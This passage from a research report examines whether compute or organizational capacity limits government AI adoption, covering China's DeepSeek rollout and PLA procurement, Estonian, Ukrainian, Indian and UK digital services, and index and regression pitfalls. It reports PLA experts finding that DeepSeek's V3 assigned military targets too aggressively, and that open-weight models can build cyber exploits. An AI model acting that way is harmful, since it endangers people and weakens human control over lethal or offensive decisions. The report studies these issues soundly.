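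GAO's findings make weak checking more plausible, but they don't show that it caused the deaths. The Responsible AI Division had its seven vacancies in the month the war started, and at least one service lacked the department's checking tools on classified networks, where targeting takes place. GAO did not investigate Minab, and no published finding connects the vacancies to the strike. Since the strike, the Pentagon has replaced Claude in Maven with other companies' models. If the fault lay in an old file or a warning no one acted on, changing models will not fix it.

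## What happens when chips are scarce? China's government and army

China's public bodies face nearly the opposite conditions to US civilian agencies. American export controls restrict their access to the most advanced AI chips, but Chinese companies publish open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and Communist Party leaders have told officials to use them. Chinese offices should have overloaded machines and waiting users if compute limits government use, and underused machines if organizational capacity does.

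### The DeepSeek rush of early 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model as open weights in January 2025, and within weeks city leaders were telling staff to use it. An Wei, the party chief of Zhengzhou, urged senior officials to "deeply study and master" such models and use them in decision-making (The Star, *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI*, 2025). Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, had installed R1 on its government network by mid-February (Jiang, Li and Yuan, *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech*, 2025). A Chinese think tank counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*.

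Most of the announced tasks were ordinary office work. Guiyang started with a chatbot, its public hotline and an emergency dispatch system. The Futian district of Shenzhen presented 70 "digital employees" with 11 main tasks across 240 kinds of service, according to Ma (2025), in *City officials looking for DeepSeek help*. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news outlet, reports that the district requires a named human supervisor for each of them. Xiamen listed more than 100 possible uses, with contact details so that companies could pitch for the work. Most involved finding errors in paperwork or similar chores, though several district offices wanted help with surveillance, as a translation by CSET shows. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.)

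Even Shanxin, a rural town in Guangxi, installed R1 on Chinese-made hardware to identify households at risk of falling back into poverty, according to Global Times' *Chinese grassroots govts apply DeepSeek to identify risks*. This suggests that a shortage of chips did not stop local governments from installing a model. However, many of these reports come from state media, and they describe launches, not whether anyone was using the systems six months later.

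### What the governments bought

Local governments and state-owned companies mostly bought "all-in-one machines", servers that come with DeepSeek already installed. The machine sits in the buyer's own building, so the buyer's data stay there. One state-owned company in Guangdong offered 400,000 yuan, roughly $55,000, for such a machine. Its tender was nearly 30 pages long, but the purchase details filled only six lines and did not mention the type of chip. Leiphone, a Chinese technology news site, quotes an industry insider who concluded that nobody at the company had ever used such a machine.

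The missing detail matters because an office that announces it has adopted DeepSeek could have installed very different models. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 335 gigabytes of chip memory even when compressed. DeepSeek also published distilled versions, which are smaller models it trained on R1's outputs. One with 70 billion parameters takes up about 35 gigabytes and fits on a single good chip, but it reasons less well.

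Demand soon collapsed. From April 2025, enquiries fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten, according to a Leiphone article that Jeffrey Ding translated in ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*. Leiphone's reporter asked many people in the industry about repeat orders and found one vendor that had any, for two machines bought by a research institute. Ding attributes this to the first buyers, who wanted to be able to say that they had adopted DeepSeek and paid little attention to which version was worth the money or what software they would need around it. Vendors also advertised adaptations as finished before doing the work.

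A large hospital's machine might have too little compute to serve enough people at once, while a small hospital's old IT could make its machine useless. Large hospitals could have added compute by buying a second machine, but almost none did.

This evidence comes from salespeople, many of them presumably disappointed, who know more about orders than about use. An office that is happy with one machine doesn't need another, and some may have moved to a shared system. Scarce compute can also look like lack of interest, because staff who get poor answers from a small model will stop using it. The Jamestown Foundation does name shortages of computing power and energy as a bottleneck for local governments. Still, most governments had stopped asking vendors for more capacity by April, and those that had run out would have kept asking.

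China's police forces are a partial test case because they have a strong interest in using AI for surveillance. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) find that most police applications were still pilots and that officers mainly used DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

### "AI Plus" and the warning that followed

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published its "AI Plus" policy, which promotes AI in six areas, including governance. The policy sets a target for "new-generation intelligent terminals" and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). Terminals are devices, so China could meet much of the target through sales of new phones and computers. The target covers the whole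 economy and doesn't specify how much work officials should do with AI.

CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* treats the 90% figure as a national adoption target and argues that China's autocratic system can solve the problem of weak demand. The rush of 2025 partly supports this. On orders from party chiefs, dozens of governments installed a model within about six weeks, faster than American agencies joined a free platform. By the test of will described earlier, they had lacked only an order to do so. But the orders did not create lasting demand for the machines, and a penetration target encourages the same kind of box-ticking.

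In October 2025 China's internet regulator issued rules for government use of large models, translated in CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. The regulator encouraged offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting, but warned them against adopting models haphazardly and told lower levels of government to use higher levels' systems.

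Sharing machines would help whether districts are short of chips or of technical staff. Suppose ten districts each own a machine that is busy 5% of the time. If their busy hours did not all coincide, one machine could do all their work at 50% of its capacity, and the other nine would be free for other uses. One competent technical team could also serve all ten districts, most of which could not hire their own.

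### Who sells AI to the army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, doesn't publish a count of its AI users as the Pentagon does, so researchers have relied on its procurement notices, many of which it posts online. CSET reviewed more than 66,000 records for a study of purchases in 2020, according to The Record's *China's PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat*, and later released the 343 AI contract notices behind the study. Most of the 273 suppliers CSET identified were private technology companies founded after 2010.

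A larger successor study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, and the study looks closely at the 338 that won at least two.

| Type of supplier (at least two awards) | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
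| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies that report no state ownership won the most contracts, 764, but state-owned defence groups won the expensive ones. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, more than any other company. Among companies that report no state ownership, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek Digital won the most, with 20. McFaul and colleagues also find that all three types of bidder won just over 60% of the contracts for which their bids were recorded. Each notice names only the three strongest bids, so the real success rates must be lower.

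The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million over two years, only about a tenth of 1% of what the Chinese military probably spent in that time. Awards rose 20% (the study reports 16%), from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, and their value rose 12.5%. Many of these contracts have nothing to do with frontier models, because the category also includes drones, robots, logistics software and virtual-reality equipment.

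Tenders show what units wanted before anyone won a contract. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on more than 9,000 tenders from the same two years and studied those for command, intelligence, surveillance and cyber work. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system, and they think many of the tenders were for trial purchases. Many tenders required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out the newest companies.

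### Which models the army wants

Once DeepSeek was available, army units began to request it by name. Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 that called for tools built on its models. The army's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, or more than 3 million over that period. Reuters counted only about a dozen such tenders for the year, according to Taiwan News (2025), and could not verify all those that Jamestown had seen, according to Taipei Times (2025). Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts. One of the largest winners was 100 Trust, a Shanxi company whose servers run mainly on Huawei chips.

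Units wanted the models for many jobs. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, reports that in August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, write documents and analyse flight paths. Another wanted to use DeepSeek to control a group of unmanned vehicles.

IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes a November 2026 report by two US House committees, which gives further examples of China's army seeking AI models. According to the summary, the army had asked by October 2024 for models from the Beijing company Zhipu to run on an office network. In May 2026 it consulted suppliers about a system that would run DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on an internal network without internet access. In July it wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help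 write medical records.

China's army can put an open-weight model on an isolated network without asking the developer, whereas the Pentagon depends on its suppliers' cooperation. The models are also strong enough for demanding work. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Model access is therefore unlikely to be what limits the army's use of AI.

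### How scarce are chips for the army?

A US congressional commission concluded that domestic chips from Huawei and Cambricon still trail the best American ones, and that the army tries to evade US export controls to get the American chips, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). In December 2025 the Pentagon's annual report on China likewise found that the army relied on smuggled American chips alongside domestic ones, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025). McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of army tenders from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware, even though many of the notices they reviewed required domestic technology. Units would be unlikely to keep requesting restricted foreign hardware, against their government's policy, if Chinese chips served them equally well.

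But the quantities were often modest. In May 2025 a military laboratory wanted 16 export-controlled Nvidia H100s for research with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Either model fits on one H100 when compressed, so 16 would be plenty for running them, and the laboratory probably wanted the chips for training.

Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200 chips in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The university won 33 army AI contracts in 2023 and 2024 and has been on an American trade blacklist since 2001. It paid about $66,000 a chip, well above the $30,000–50,000 that a chip costs in a typical frontier cluster, though the price may have included other equipment.

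Renting was much cheaper. In January the university's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, each for about 441,000 yuan, for servers with eight H200s. If each contract covered one server, the school paid a little over $1.50 per chip per hour, which a university department can afford. If each covered more, the rate was lower. The school used the chips to adapt and train models, which takes more computing power than answering questions from a few officers.

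China as a whole is short of chips. Reuters found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects that use restricted Nvidia chips. At frontier-cluster prices, that would buy 60,000 to 100,000 chips, at most about one typical frontier cluster. Having so few is a serious handicap for a country with several companies training frontier models, but a small fraction of those chips would be enough to run office assistants for a large army.

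Other evidence suggests that the controls have affected military use less than training. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024), by the commercial data firm Datenna, found no significant fall in AI chip purchases by army-linked bodies after Washington tightened its controls in 2022, though buyers could have switched to weaker chips. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that open models let Chinese developers stay near the frontier despite limited compute. Chinese military researchers have also trained small specialized models on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Such models can run locally on modest hardware.

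### What Chinese military researchers complain about

Cheung and Lau summarize a disagreement among the army's researchers about DeepSeek. Supporters at the National University of Defense Technology value it partly because it runs on Chinese chips. They see it as especially useful in electronic warfare, where it could combine radar, satellite and drone data. Some of the enthusiasm is based on doubtful claims. For example, researchers praise DeepSeek for being an eighth of the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

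The sceptics' complaints are mostly about reliability and control:

- **Networks.** Response times fluctuate, and results are hard to reproduce when the network is under stress, as it would be in a war.
- **Testing.** Evaluators have tried the models on samples too small to support firm conclusions.
- **Trust.** Experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy found that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Others fear that officers will not be able to trace how a model reached a decision, or say who is accountable for it.
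- **Data.** Open-source components could expose code, leak information or let an enemy manipulate the system.

The artillery academy's experts raise one hardware problem: R1 is too big for small drones. Weight and battery power limit what a drone can run, so even unrestricted access to Nvidia's best data-centre chips would not solve this. Cheung and Lau also list limited compute and a lack of training chips among the remaining obstacles.

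The army's officers are another difficulty. Probasco and colleagues explain that Chinese military leaders distrust their officers' decision-making and want AI to make up for it. This gives the army an unusually strong motive to adopt AI, but it also makes safe use unusually hard, because an officer whose judgement is too poor to plan an attack is unlikely to notice when the software's plan is wrong and overrule it. The tenders also include many requests for tools that move data between incompatible networks, the same work that slows civilian agencies elsewhere.

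Military researchers publish only what their superiors allow, and they may find it safer to complain about testing than about a national chip shortage. Even so, more chips would not fix most of the problems they describe.

### What a procurement record can prove

Each kind of document covers a different stage between wanting a tool and using it.

| Evidence | Period | Number | What it shows | What it leaves open |
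|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and patents (Reuters) | To 2026 | Over 80 | What researchers tried | Whether any unit wanted it |
| Tenders (Probasco and colleagues) | 2023–24 | Over 9,000 | What units intended to buy | Whether anyone supplied it |
| Awards (McFaul and colleagues) | 2023–24 | 2,857 | What units agreed to buy | Whether it arrived, worked or found users |

The share of requests that led to a purchase can't be calculated from these records. There are fewer than a third as many awards as tenders, but the researchers collected the two sets separately, and award notices from January to April 2023 are missing. Secret contracts appear in neither set. The army publishes tenders partly to attract companies it has not worked with before, so the public record probably exaggerates the share of small experiments and private firms.

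A tender is weak evidence of what the army has built or used. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province sought a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite another notice for a cyber training range, dated 10 July, that uses the same two phrases. The army may have built two such ranges, or it may still have been trying to buy the first. The committees did not identify any live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

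The evidence on chips has the same weakness. A tender for 16 H100s does not show that the laboratory received them. If it did not, the record would not show whether the project stopped, switched to Huawei chips or rented time on someone else's server. None of these studies names a military project that failed for lack of compute, but their sources would seldom reveal such a failure.

Renewals, maintenance contracts and second orders would be better evidence, since few units keep paying for something they do not use. Leiphone learned more about local governments by asking vendors about repeat sales than anyone had from the 72 announcements. Researchers could search the army's notices for repeat purchases.

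## Do states with strong digital foundations adopt AI faster?

Chinese districts installed DeepSeek within weeks, but the model could not look up a resident until engineers connected it to the district's records. Some states did this kind of work long before frontier models existed, by building digital public infrastructure, meaning shared state systems such as digital identity, payments and data exchange on which agencies can build services. If organizational capacity limits government use of AI, these states should start using it sooner than others with the same access to models. Estonia, India and Ukraine are the best-known examples, and their results in adopting AI are mixed.

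### What earlier e-government projects taught

In 2003 Richard Heeks, who studies technology and development at the University of Manchester, estimated that 35% of e-government projects in developing countries failed totally, 50% failed partially and 15% succeeded. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) includes his definitions. A project failed totally if the agency either never put the system into use or abandoned it at once. It failed partially if it missed major goals or had significant undesirable outcomes, and it succeeded if most of the groups involved got what they mainly wanted.

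In *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, Heeks (2003) attributed these failures to "design-reality gaps", the differences between what a project's designers assumed and what the office was like. The paper's checklist covers seven dimensions: information, technology, processes, objectives and values, staffing and skills, management, and time and money. A reviewer scores each gap from 0 to 10, and a project scoring near the maximum of 70 will almost certainly fail unless its managers shrink the gaps.

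If the hypothetical benefits agency scores 6 on each of the seven dimensions, its total is 42. Buying the best model might cut the technology gap from 6 to 1, which lowers the total to 37. Most of what remains comes from incomplete claim files, unclear authority and untrained staff. The sum treats all seven gaps as equally important, which they surely are not, but it explains why better tools so often disappointed the offices that bought them.

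The failure rates are rough. Masiero, who studies information systems in developing countries, notes that such survey figures depend on their time and place. The category of partial failure is also so broad that it would include nearly all large IT projects anywhere. The explanation for the failures has held up better than the rates. In a later review of e-government failures in developing countries, Kissaka, an engineer at the University of Dar es Salaam, identified 18 causes. The most common was poor work on requirements, meaning that nobody had properly established what the system needed to do. Poor project management was also among the most common.

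Digital projects fail in rich countries too. HealthCare.gov, the US website where people buy private insurance under the 2010 health reform, broke down on its first day in October 2013, and in early November it was working only 42% of the time. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge at the health department (HHS), had signed 60 contracts with 33 companies, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Federal Marketplace Inadequacies in Contract Planning and Procurement*.

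The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors and judged the lack of clear leadership to be the most serious fault in the HealthCare.gov project. Staff spent so long settling policy that they had too little time left to build the site. Managers resisted bad news. Seven people held one director's post during the five years under review. People had suggested since 2011 that CMS hire a company to coordinate the others, but it did so only after the launch. The board that was supposed to control changes to the system seldom met.

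The site then recovered within two months. CMS repaired the existing code, hired the coordinator, brought in outside engineers, put officials and contractors on one team and postponed nonessential features. By the end of November the site was working more than 90% of the time. By the end of the first enrolment period in March 2014, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan.

Lack of money was not HealthCare.gov's problem, since the estimated value of its six main contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million, partly because CMS paid contractors to correct defects. The site's recovery depended on server capacity as well as better organization. A server shortage slowed repairs until the hosting company added capacity in mid-November. Even in this standard example of a project that had money but lacked organizational capacity, organization and server capacity improved in the same month, so the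 timing alone cannot show how much each mattered.

### How the shared systems work

Estonia started in 2001 with X-Road, a system for passing data between agencies that keep their own databases. Suppose a health office needs a patient's current address from the population register. The office's computer sends the request to a gateway on its own premises, which signs and encrypts it and sends it straight to the register's gateway. That gateway checks whether the register's owner has agreed to answer this kind of question from this office, so no official has to approve each request. If the owner has agreed, the address comes back the same way, and both gateways keep a signed, time-stamped record.

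A shared system avoids more work as the number of registers grows. Linking each of 181 registers directly to every other would take 181 × 180 ÷ 2 = 16,290 links, whereas a shared system needs one connection per register. The true reduction is smaller because most pairs of registers never need to exchange data. Still, an agency that wants a new source of data can negotiate permission without having to commission software.

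| Country | System | What people use it for | Who runs it | In use since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | X-Road | Passing data between agencies | Information System Authority | 2001 |
| Estonia | ID card | Proving identity and signing online | The state | 2002 |
| India | Aadhaar | Proving identity by fingerprint, iris scan or phone code | Unique Identification Authority of India | 2010 |
| India | UPI | Sending money between banks in seconds | National Payments Corporation of India, which banks own | 2016 |
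| Ukraine | Trembita | Passing data between registers | A state enterprise under the digital ministry | 2018 or 2019 |
| Ukraine | Diia | Showing documents and requesting services by phone | Ministry of Digital Transformation | 2020 |

Ukraine built its data exchange system, Trembita, on Estonia's X-Road, according to Diia's *System of Electronic Interaction of State Electronic Information Resources*. The European Commission's *Digital Government Factsheets Ukraine 2019* (2019) dates Trembita's launch to 2018, while the e-Governance Academy's *Ukraine is digital by design* gives 2019. The academy, an Estonian foundation that put the system in place with EU money, says that before Trembita, ministries worked separately, registers could not exchange data and no leader had the power to change this.

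In 2019, Ukraine put a new Ministry of Digital Transformation in charge and gave every ministry a chief digital transformation officer. The Diia app followed in 2020, and the e-Governance Academy counted 22 million users by April 2025, about 60% of the population. Trembita had handled 14 billion exchanges among more than 150 registers by June 2025. Cybernetica, the Estonian company that built it, later counted 23 billion exchanges, 181 registers and over 270 institutions. These totals come from the builders, and an exchange may be a routine automatic check, so they are better evidence that agencies use the system than that citizens get faster decisions. Brookings' *Digital resilience in a time of war* (2024) says Diia was cheap to build and maintain and highly resistant to corruption, but notes that millions of Ukrainians were still offline.

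India's digital systems operate on a much larger scale. Aadhaar gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. A bank or ration shop sends the number and a fingerprint to the issuing authority to check that they match. The authority issued the first number in September 2010 and passed a billion in 2016. UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, lets a customer of one bank pay a customer of another through any participating app. By August 2025 Indians were making more than 20 billion UPI payments a month.

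A shared system can also spread a mistake quickly. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran a randomized experiment on biometric checks in a subsidized food programme with 15 million beneficiaries in the Indian state of Jharkhand. Requiring the checks did not by itself reduce leakage, and it cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously registered an ID. An AI service that relies on the same identity check will miss those people too, however good the model is.

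### What each country has built on top

#### Ukraine

Diia.AI, an assistant for public services, opened on Ukraine's government portal in September 2025. According to *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, it ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's smaller and faster models, in Google's commercial cloud and advised on more than 200 services. It could also issue an income certificate. A user types a request in ordinary language, the model identifies the service, and the state's existing software produces the document. The model has a small role because the identity check and the connection to the register already existed.

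By March 2026 over 200,000 people had tried it and received about 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). That is about three certificates per hundred users, so most people evidently wanted advice or were curious.

Use of Ukraine's Diia.AI assistant jumped when it moved into the phone app on 14 May. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) lists three services, which are residence certificates for adults, residence certificates for children, and paying traffic fines. Within a month 3 million people had used it, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026). By then the portal version had received 2 million messages from about 350,000 people, an average of fewer than six each. In November the digital minister,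 Oksana Ferchuk, wrote that Diia.AI had helped 3.7 million people in three months (Ferchuk, 2026, in *Створюємо технологічне майбутнє під час війни*).

That is about a sixth of Diia's users, and many more people than a new government website would normally attract. But the app version sends users a chat message with a payment link when they are fined. If the ministry counts everyone who opened one of these messages, much of the growth comes from Ukrainians getting traffic fines. The figures also don't show whether the same 3 million people came back each month or whether most tried the assistant once. The ministry still called the assistant an open beta in May.

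Ukraine got this far without a large stock of its own chips. It rented the model, and British and Swiss aid helped pay for the work on the app. It is much poorer than the states that lead most rankings of AI readiness. Its experience suggests that a state can offer an AI service to millions without its own compute, though a chat about a certificate uses few tokens. Kyiv is worried enough about depending on Google that Ferchuk names "sovereign AI" as a next priority. The state keeps its main data centres underground and its backups in clouds abroad, so it already relies on foreign companies for part of its resilience.

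Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation says its lawyers used AI to cut document review from several weeks to 72 hours. The ministry also trains officials to use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It has an interest in making this claim and offers no comparison with similar documents reviewed without AI. It is also the part of the Ukrainian state most likely to use AI well.

#### Estonia

Estonia has had strong digital foundations the longest, and it started on an assistant earlier. In February 2020, the government published its vision for Bürokratt, a network of chatbots through which people could reach any public service (OECD, *Burokratt*, 2025). It planned for Bürokratt to cover all of the state's roughly 3,000 online services by text and voice, according to the European Commission. The EU committed €53 million from its recovery fund to Bürokratt and a related project, with an assistant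 due by the end of 2025 (European Commission, *Bürokratt programme and national virtual assistant platform and ecosystem*).

In June 2026, Estonia's assistant could help people find information about public services and pass them to a member of staff if it couldn't help, according to the country's Information System Authority. Estonia had the most mature data exchange, but its assistant did less than Ukraine's chat service, which was issuing documents. Ukraine had copied the exchange nearly two decades after Estonia built it. The Estonian authority has a separate project, Aruait, to work out the rules and technology that would let agencies use autonomous assistants safely.

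Cost does not explain the difference. The software is free, and hosting costs an institution about €150 a month, plus a charge if it uses large language models, according to *Bürokratt*, a profile by Apolitical, a network for public servants. To join, an institution mainly has to collect and tidy the information its chatbot will use. X-Road does not help with this because it moves structured records such as addresses and dates of birth, while a chatbot that explains services needs accurate and consistent web pages.

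Timing probably mattered as well. Estonia designed Bürokratt before capable language models were on general sale. GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’* reports that the government was still planning to add a large language model, followed from 2026 by personalised agents and a model adapted to Estonian. Ukraine began its assistant after Google had a suitable model to rent. An early start with older technology can slow the move to newer technology. Slower adoption could also partly reflect less need, since Estonians who can already file a tax return in a few minutes may have little use for a chat that does it.

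Language also limits Estonia's use of AI. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language tests models on Estonian and finds that simpler and cheaper ones often do worse. An Estonian agency may therefore need a more expensive model than an English-speaking one for the same job. Eesti.ai, the national AI initiative, will choose among commercial, European, open-source and local tools case by case, according to Eesti Elu, an Estonian-Canadian newspaper. There seems to be no public count of Bürokratt's users to compare with Ukraine's 3.7 million, which Estonia could not match with a population of about 1.4 million.

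#### India

India's services mostly add speech and translation to information about welfare schemes. Jugalbandi, a 2023 WhatsApp chatbot, combined language models from AI4Bharat, an Indian research centre, with OpenAI's models, accessed through Microsoft's cloud. It initially covered 171 of about 20,000 government programmes. In the same year, the agriculture ministry launched Kisan e-Mitra, a voice chatbot for farmers who receive a cash benefit. By 2025, the ministry was reporting about 20,000 questions a day in 11 languages and about 9.5 million in total.

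That total comes to about one question for every ten farmers on the scheme over two years. Aadhaar and UPI let the state identify farmers and pay the benefit into their accounts, but they did not lead many farmers to ask the chatbot about it. In 2025 the Aadhaar authority also hired Sarvam, an Indian AI company, to provide voice services with models running on the authority's own machines. The authority chose this arrangement to keep control over identity data, and accepted a smaller choice of models.

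The experience of the three countries suggests that digital foundations make it faster to connect a model to records and considerably easier to reach users. The 3 million Ukrainians began using the assistant when it appeared in an app they already had. Foundations did not determine how soon a government started, what it let the assistant do or whether people needed it.

### The UK: money and model access over old systems

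The UK has plenty of access to American models but weaker shared systems than Estonia or Ukraine. It has had no national identity card since it scrapped its last scheme in 2010. GOV.UK Verify, a later attempt at a common login, aimed for 25 million users by 2020 but had 3.6 million in early 2019. The government closed it in 2023 and moved services to GOV.UK One Login.

The National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, surveyed public bodies in autumn 2023 and published the results in March 2024. Of the 87 that replied, 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two uses, and 70% were piloting or planning it. The survey shows the government's starting point, since ChatGPT was less than a year old when it was carried out.

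In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that follows up the auditors' work, reported on the barriers to AI adoption in government. An estimated 28% of central government systems met the official definition of legacy, which roughly means out of date and hard to maintain or secure. The government had not funded repairs for 21 of the 72 highest-risk ones. About half of the digital and data posts that the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. The committee also reported that 70% of public bodies had named a shortage of AI skills as a barrier, but that figure came from the 2023 survey and was well over a year old when the newspapers quoted it.

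Old systems hold back agents that must open and change records much more than they hold back assistants that draft memos. The 28% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing which systems it covers. If they include the main benefit and tax systems, a small share of software could delay a large share of the state's work.

Since then the government has merged its central digital teams into an enlarged Government Digital Service. It announced a national digital identity in September 2025, and the following January it dropped the plan to make it compulsory for workers. Departments have also rolled out AI assistants widely, as the Copilot trials showed. The limit on deeper use seems to have changed less. In January 2026 the government announced that Anthropic would help build an assistant for job seekers on GOV.UK, but in April the Department for Work and Pensions was still not using generative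 AI to help claimants directly.

Comparing this with Diia.AI doesn't show that Ukraine is ahead because of Trembita, since the tasks differ. A residence certificate repeats what a register already holds, and a mistake is easy to see, whereas a benefit claim requires a judgement about someone's health, work or household that the claimant has a legal right to challenge. A fair comparison would measure how long each country took to offer the same task, such as issuing proof of address.

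### What country rankings can measure

With only three or four cases, anyone can pick a pair that supports their argument. Rankings should help because they cover nearly every state, but they differ greatly in what they count.

| Index | What goes into it | Trouble when used to explain government use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index | Policy, governance, infrastructure, talent and, in the latest edition, public-sector adoption | Mixes capacity, compute and the outcome in one score |
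| World Bank GovTech Maturity Index | Core government systems, online services, citizen engagement, and supporting laws and skills | Covers the foundations well but not the use of frontier models |
| CNAS Sovereign AI index | National AI projects, their foreign partners, computing power | Counts what a country builds, though agencies mostly rent |

A state's ranking can also change for reasons that have little to do with how its offices work. Ukraine climbed 13 places in the Oxford Insights ranking, according to *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026) from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. But Oxford Insights changed its framework for the 2025 edition, so some of the climb may come from that change. The World Bank relies heavily on what governments report about themselves. A published law or strategy counts in such scores whether or not anyone follows it.

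The rankings also disagree. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites a comparison of seven AI-readiness indices that found average correlations of only 33–47% between them. If each index equals true readiness plus its own random error, and any two correlate at 0.4, then only 40% of the variation in an index comes from readiness, and a simple regression of AI use on that index would recover only about 40% of the true effect. A researcher who found a weak relationship could not tell whether readiness mattered little or the index measured it badly.

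*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) usefully describes each jurisdiction's compute, economy and talent separately from the score it gives that jurisdiction's AI policy. It also distinguishes public supercomputers, companies' private clusters and commercial cloud regions, since a government may have one of these without being able to make practical use of the others. The comparison describes India as combining digital public infrastructure with fast-growing AI capability. However, the eight jurisdictions were hand-picked, and the scores cover only what policies provide on paper.

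### A regression that comes close to the question

*The Chancellor Trap* is one of the few papers to analyze data over time. It argues that officials who rely on AI to sort and draft documents keep the formal power to decide but lose the practical power to check its work, as Chinese emperors did with the ministers who controlled their paperwork. If so, competent administrations would contain AI failures internally, and the public would hear of fewer.

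*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) tests this with data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, 80 country-years in all. Its model compares each country with itself in other years and allows for a steady trend. Niu measures capacity with the previous year's scores on parts of the United Nations' e-government index, using the Human Capital Index for education and the Online Service Index for digital services.

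| Outcome | Capacity measure | Estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers as a share of the workforce (log scale) | Human Capital Index | 0.492 (0.261) |
| Whether the press or public recorded any AI incident | Online Service Index | −1.004 (0.498) |
| Number of incidents per million people (log scale), once there was one | Online Service Index | −0.018 (0.124) |

The index runs from 0 to 1, so the second row means that a 0.1 rise in online services was associated with about a ten percentage point lower chance of a recorded AI incident that year. The value in the third row is close to zero. Niu interprets this pattern as a sign that incidents in digital administrations are less likely to be recorded, but accepts that these administrations might be safer.

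The estimates are fragile. The first two are each about twice their standard error, which is not significant at the 5% level with only ten countries. A second version of the incident model is significant, but it uses only the six countries that had years both with and without an incident. The UN publishes its index every two years, so the 80 country-years contain only 40 or 50 separate measurements of capacity.

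More important here, neither outcome measures government use of AI. A country's AI workers are mostly in companies, and an incident may involve a private firm's chatbot. The statistical models also include no measure of compute or access to AI models. Niu's result is useful on the visibility of failures, which Niu set out to study. It suggests that repeating Heeks's exercise for AI, by counting known failures in each country, would make some well-run states look better than they are. The Dutch benefits affair and Robodebt both took years to become scandals in countries with capable administrations.

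### Separating capacity from compute

Even perfect indices would leave a deeper difficulty, because rich states have more of everything. A researcher might estimate

AI use = *a* + *b* × capacity + *c* × compute + error

across countries, hoping that *b* and *c* would show which matters more. If capacity and compute rise together, the model has few countries in which one is high and the other low, and only those countries reveal the separate effects. The variance of the estimate of *b* grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between the two. If *r* is 0.9, the factor is about 5.3, and 190 countries provide about as much information as 36 would if the two were unrelated.

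Measurement error adds a bias toward compute, because researchers can count chips fairly accurately but have to guess at capacity from laws, surveys and websites. When two causes are correlated and a researcher measures one of them badly, the regression attributes some of its effect to the other. A study could therefore find that compute drives government use of AI even if capacity had most of the effect.

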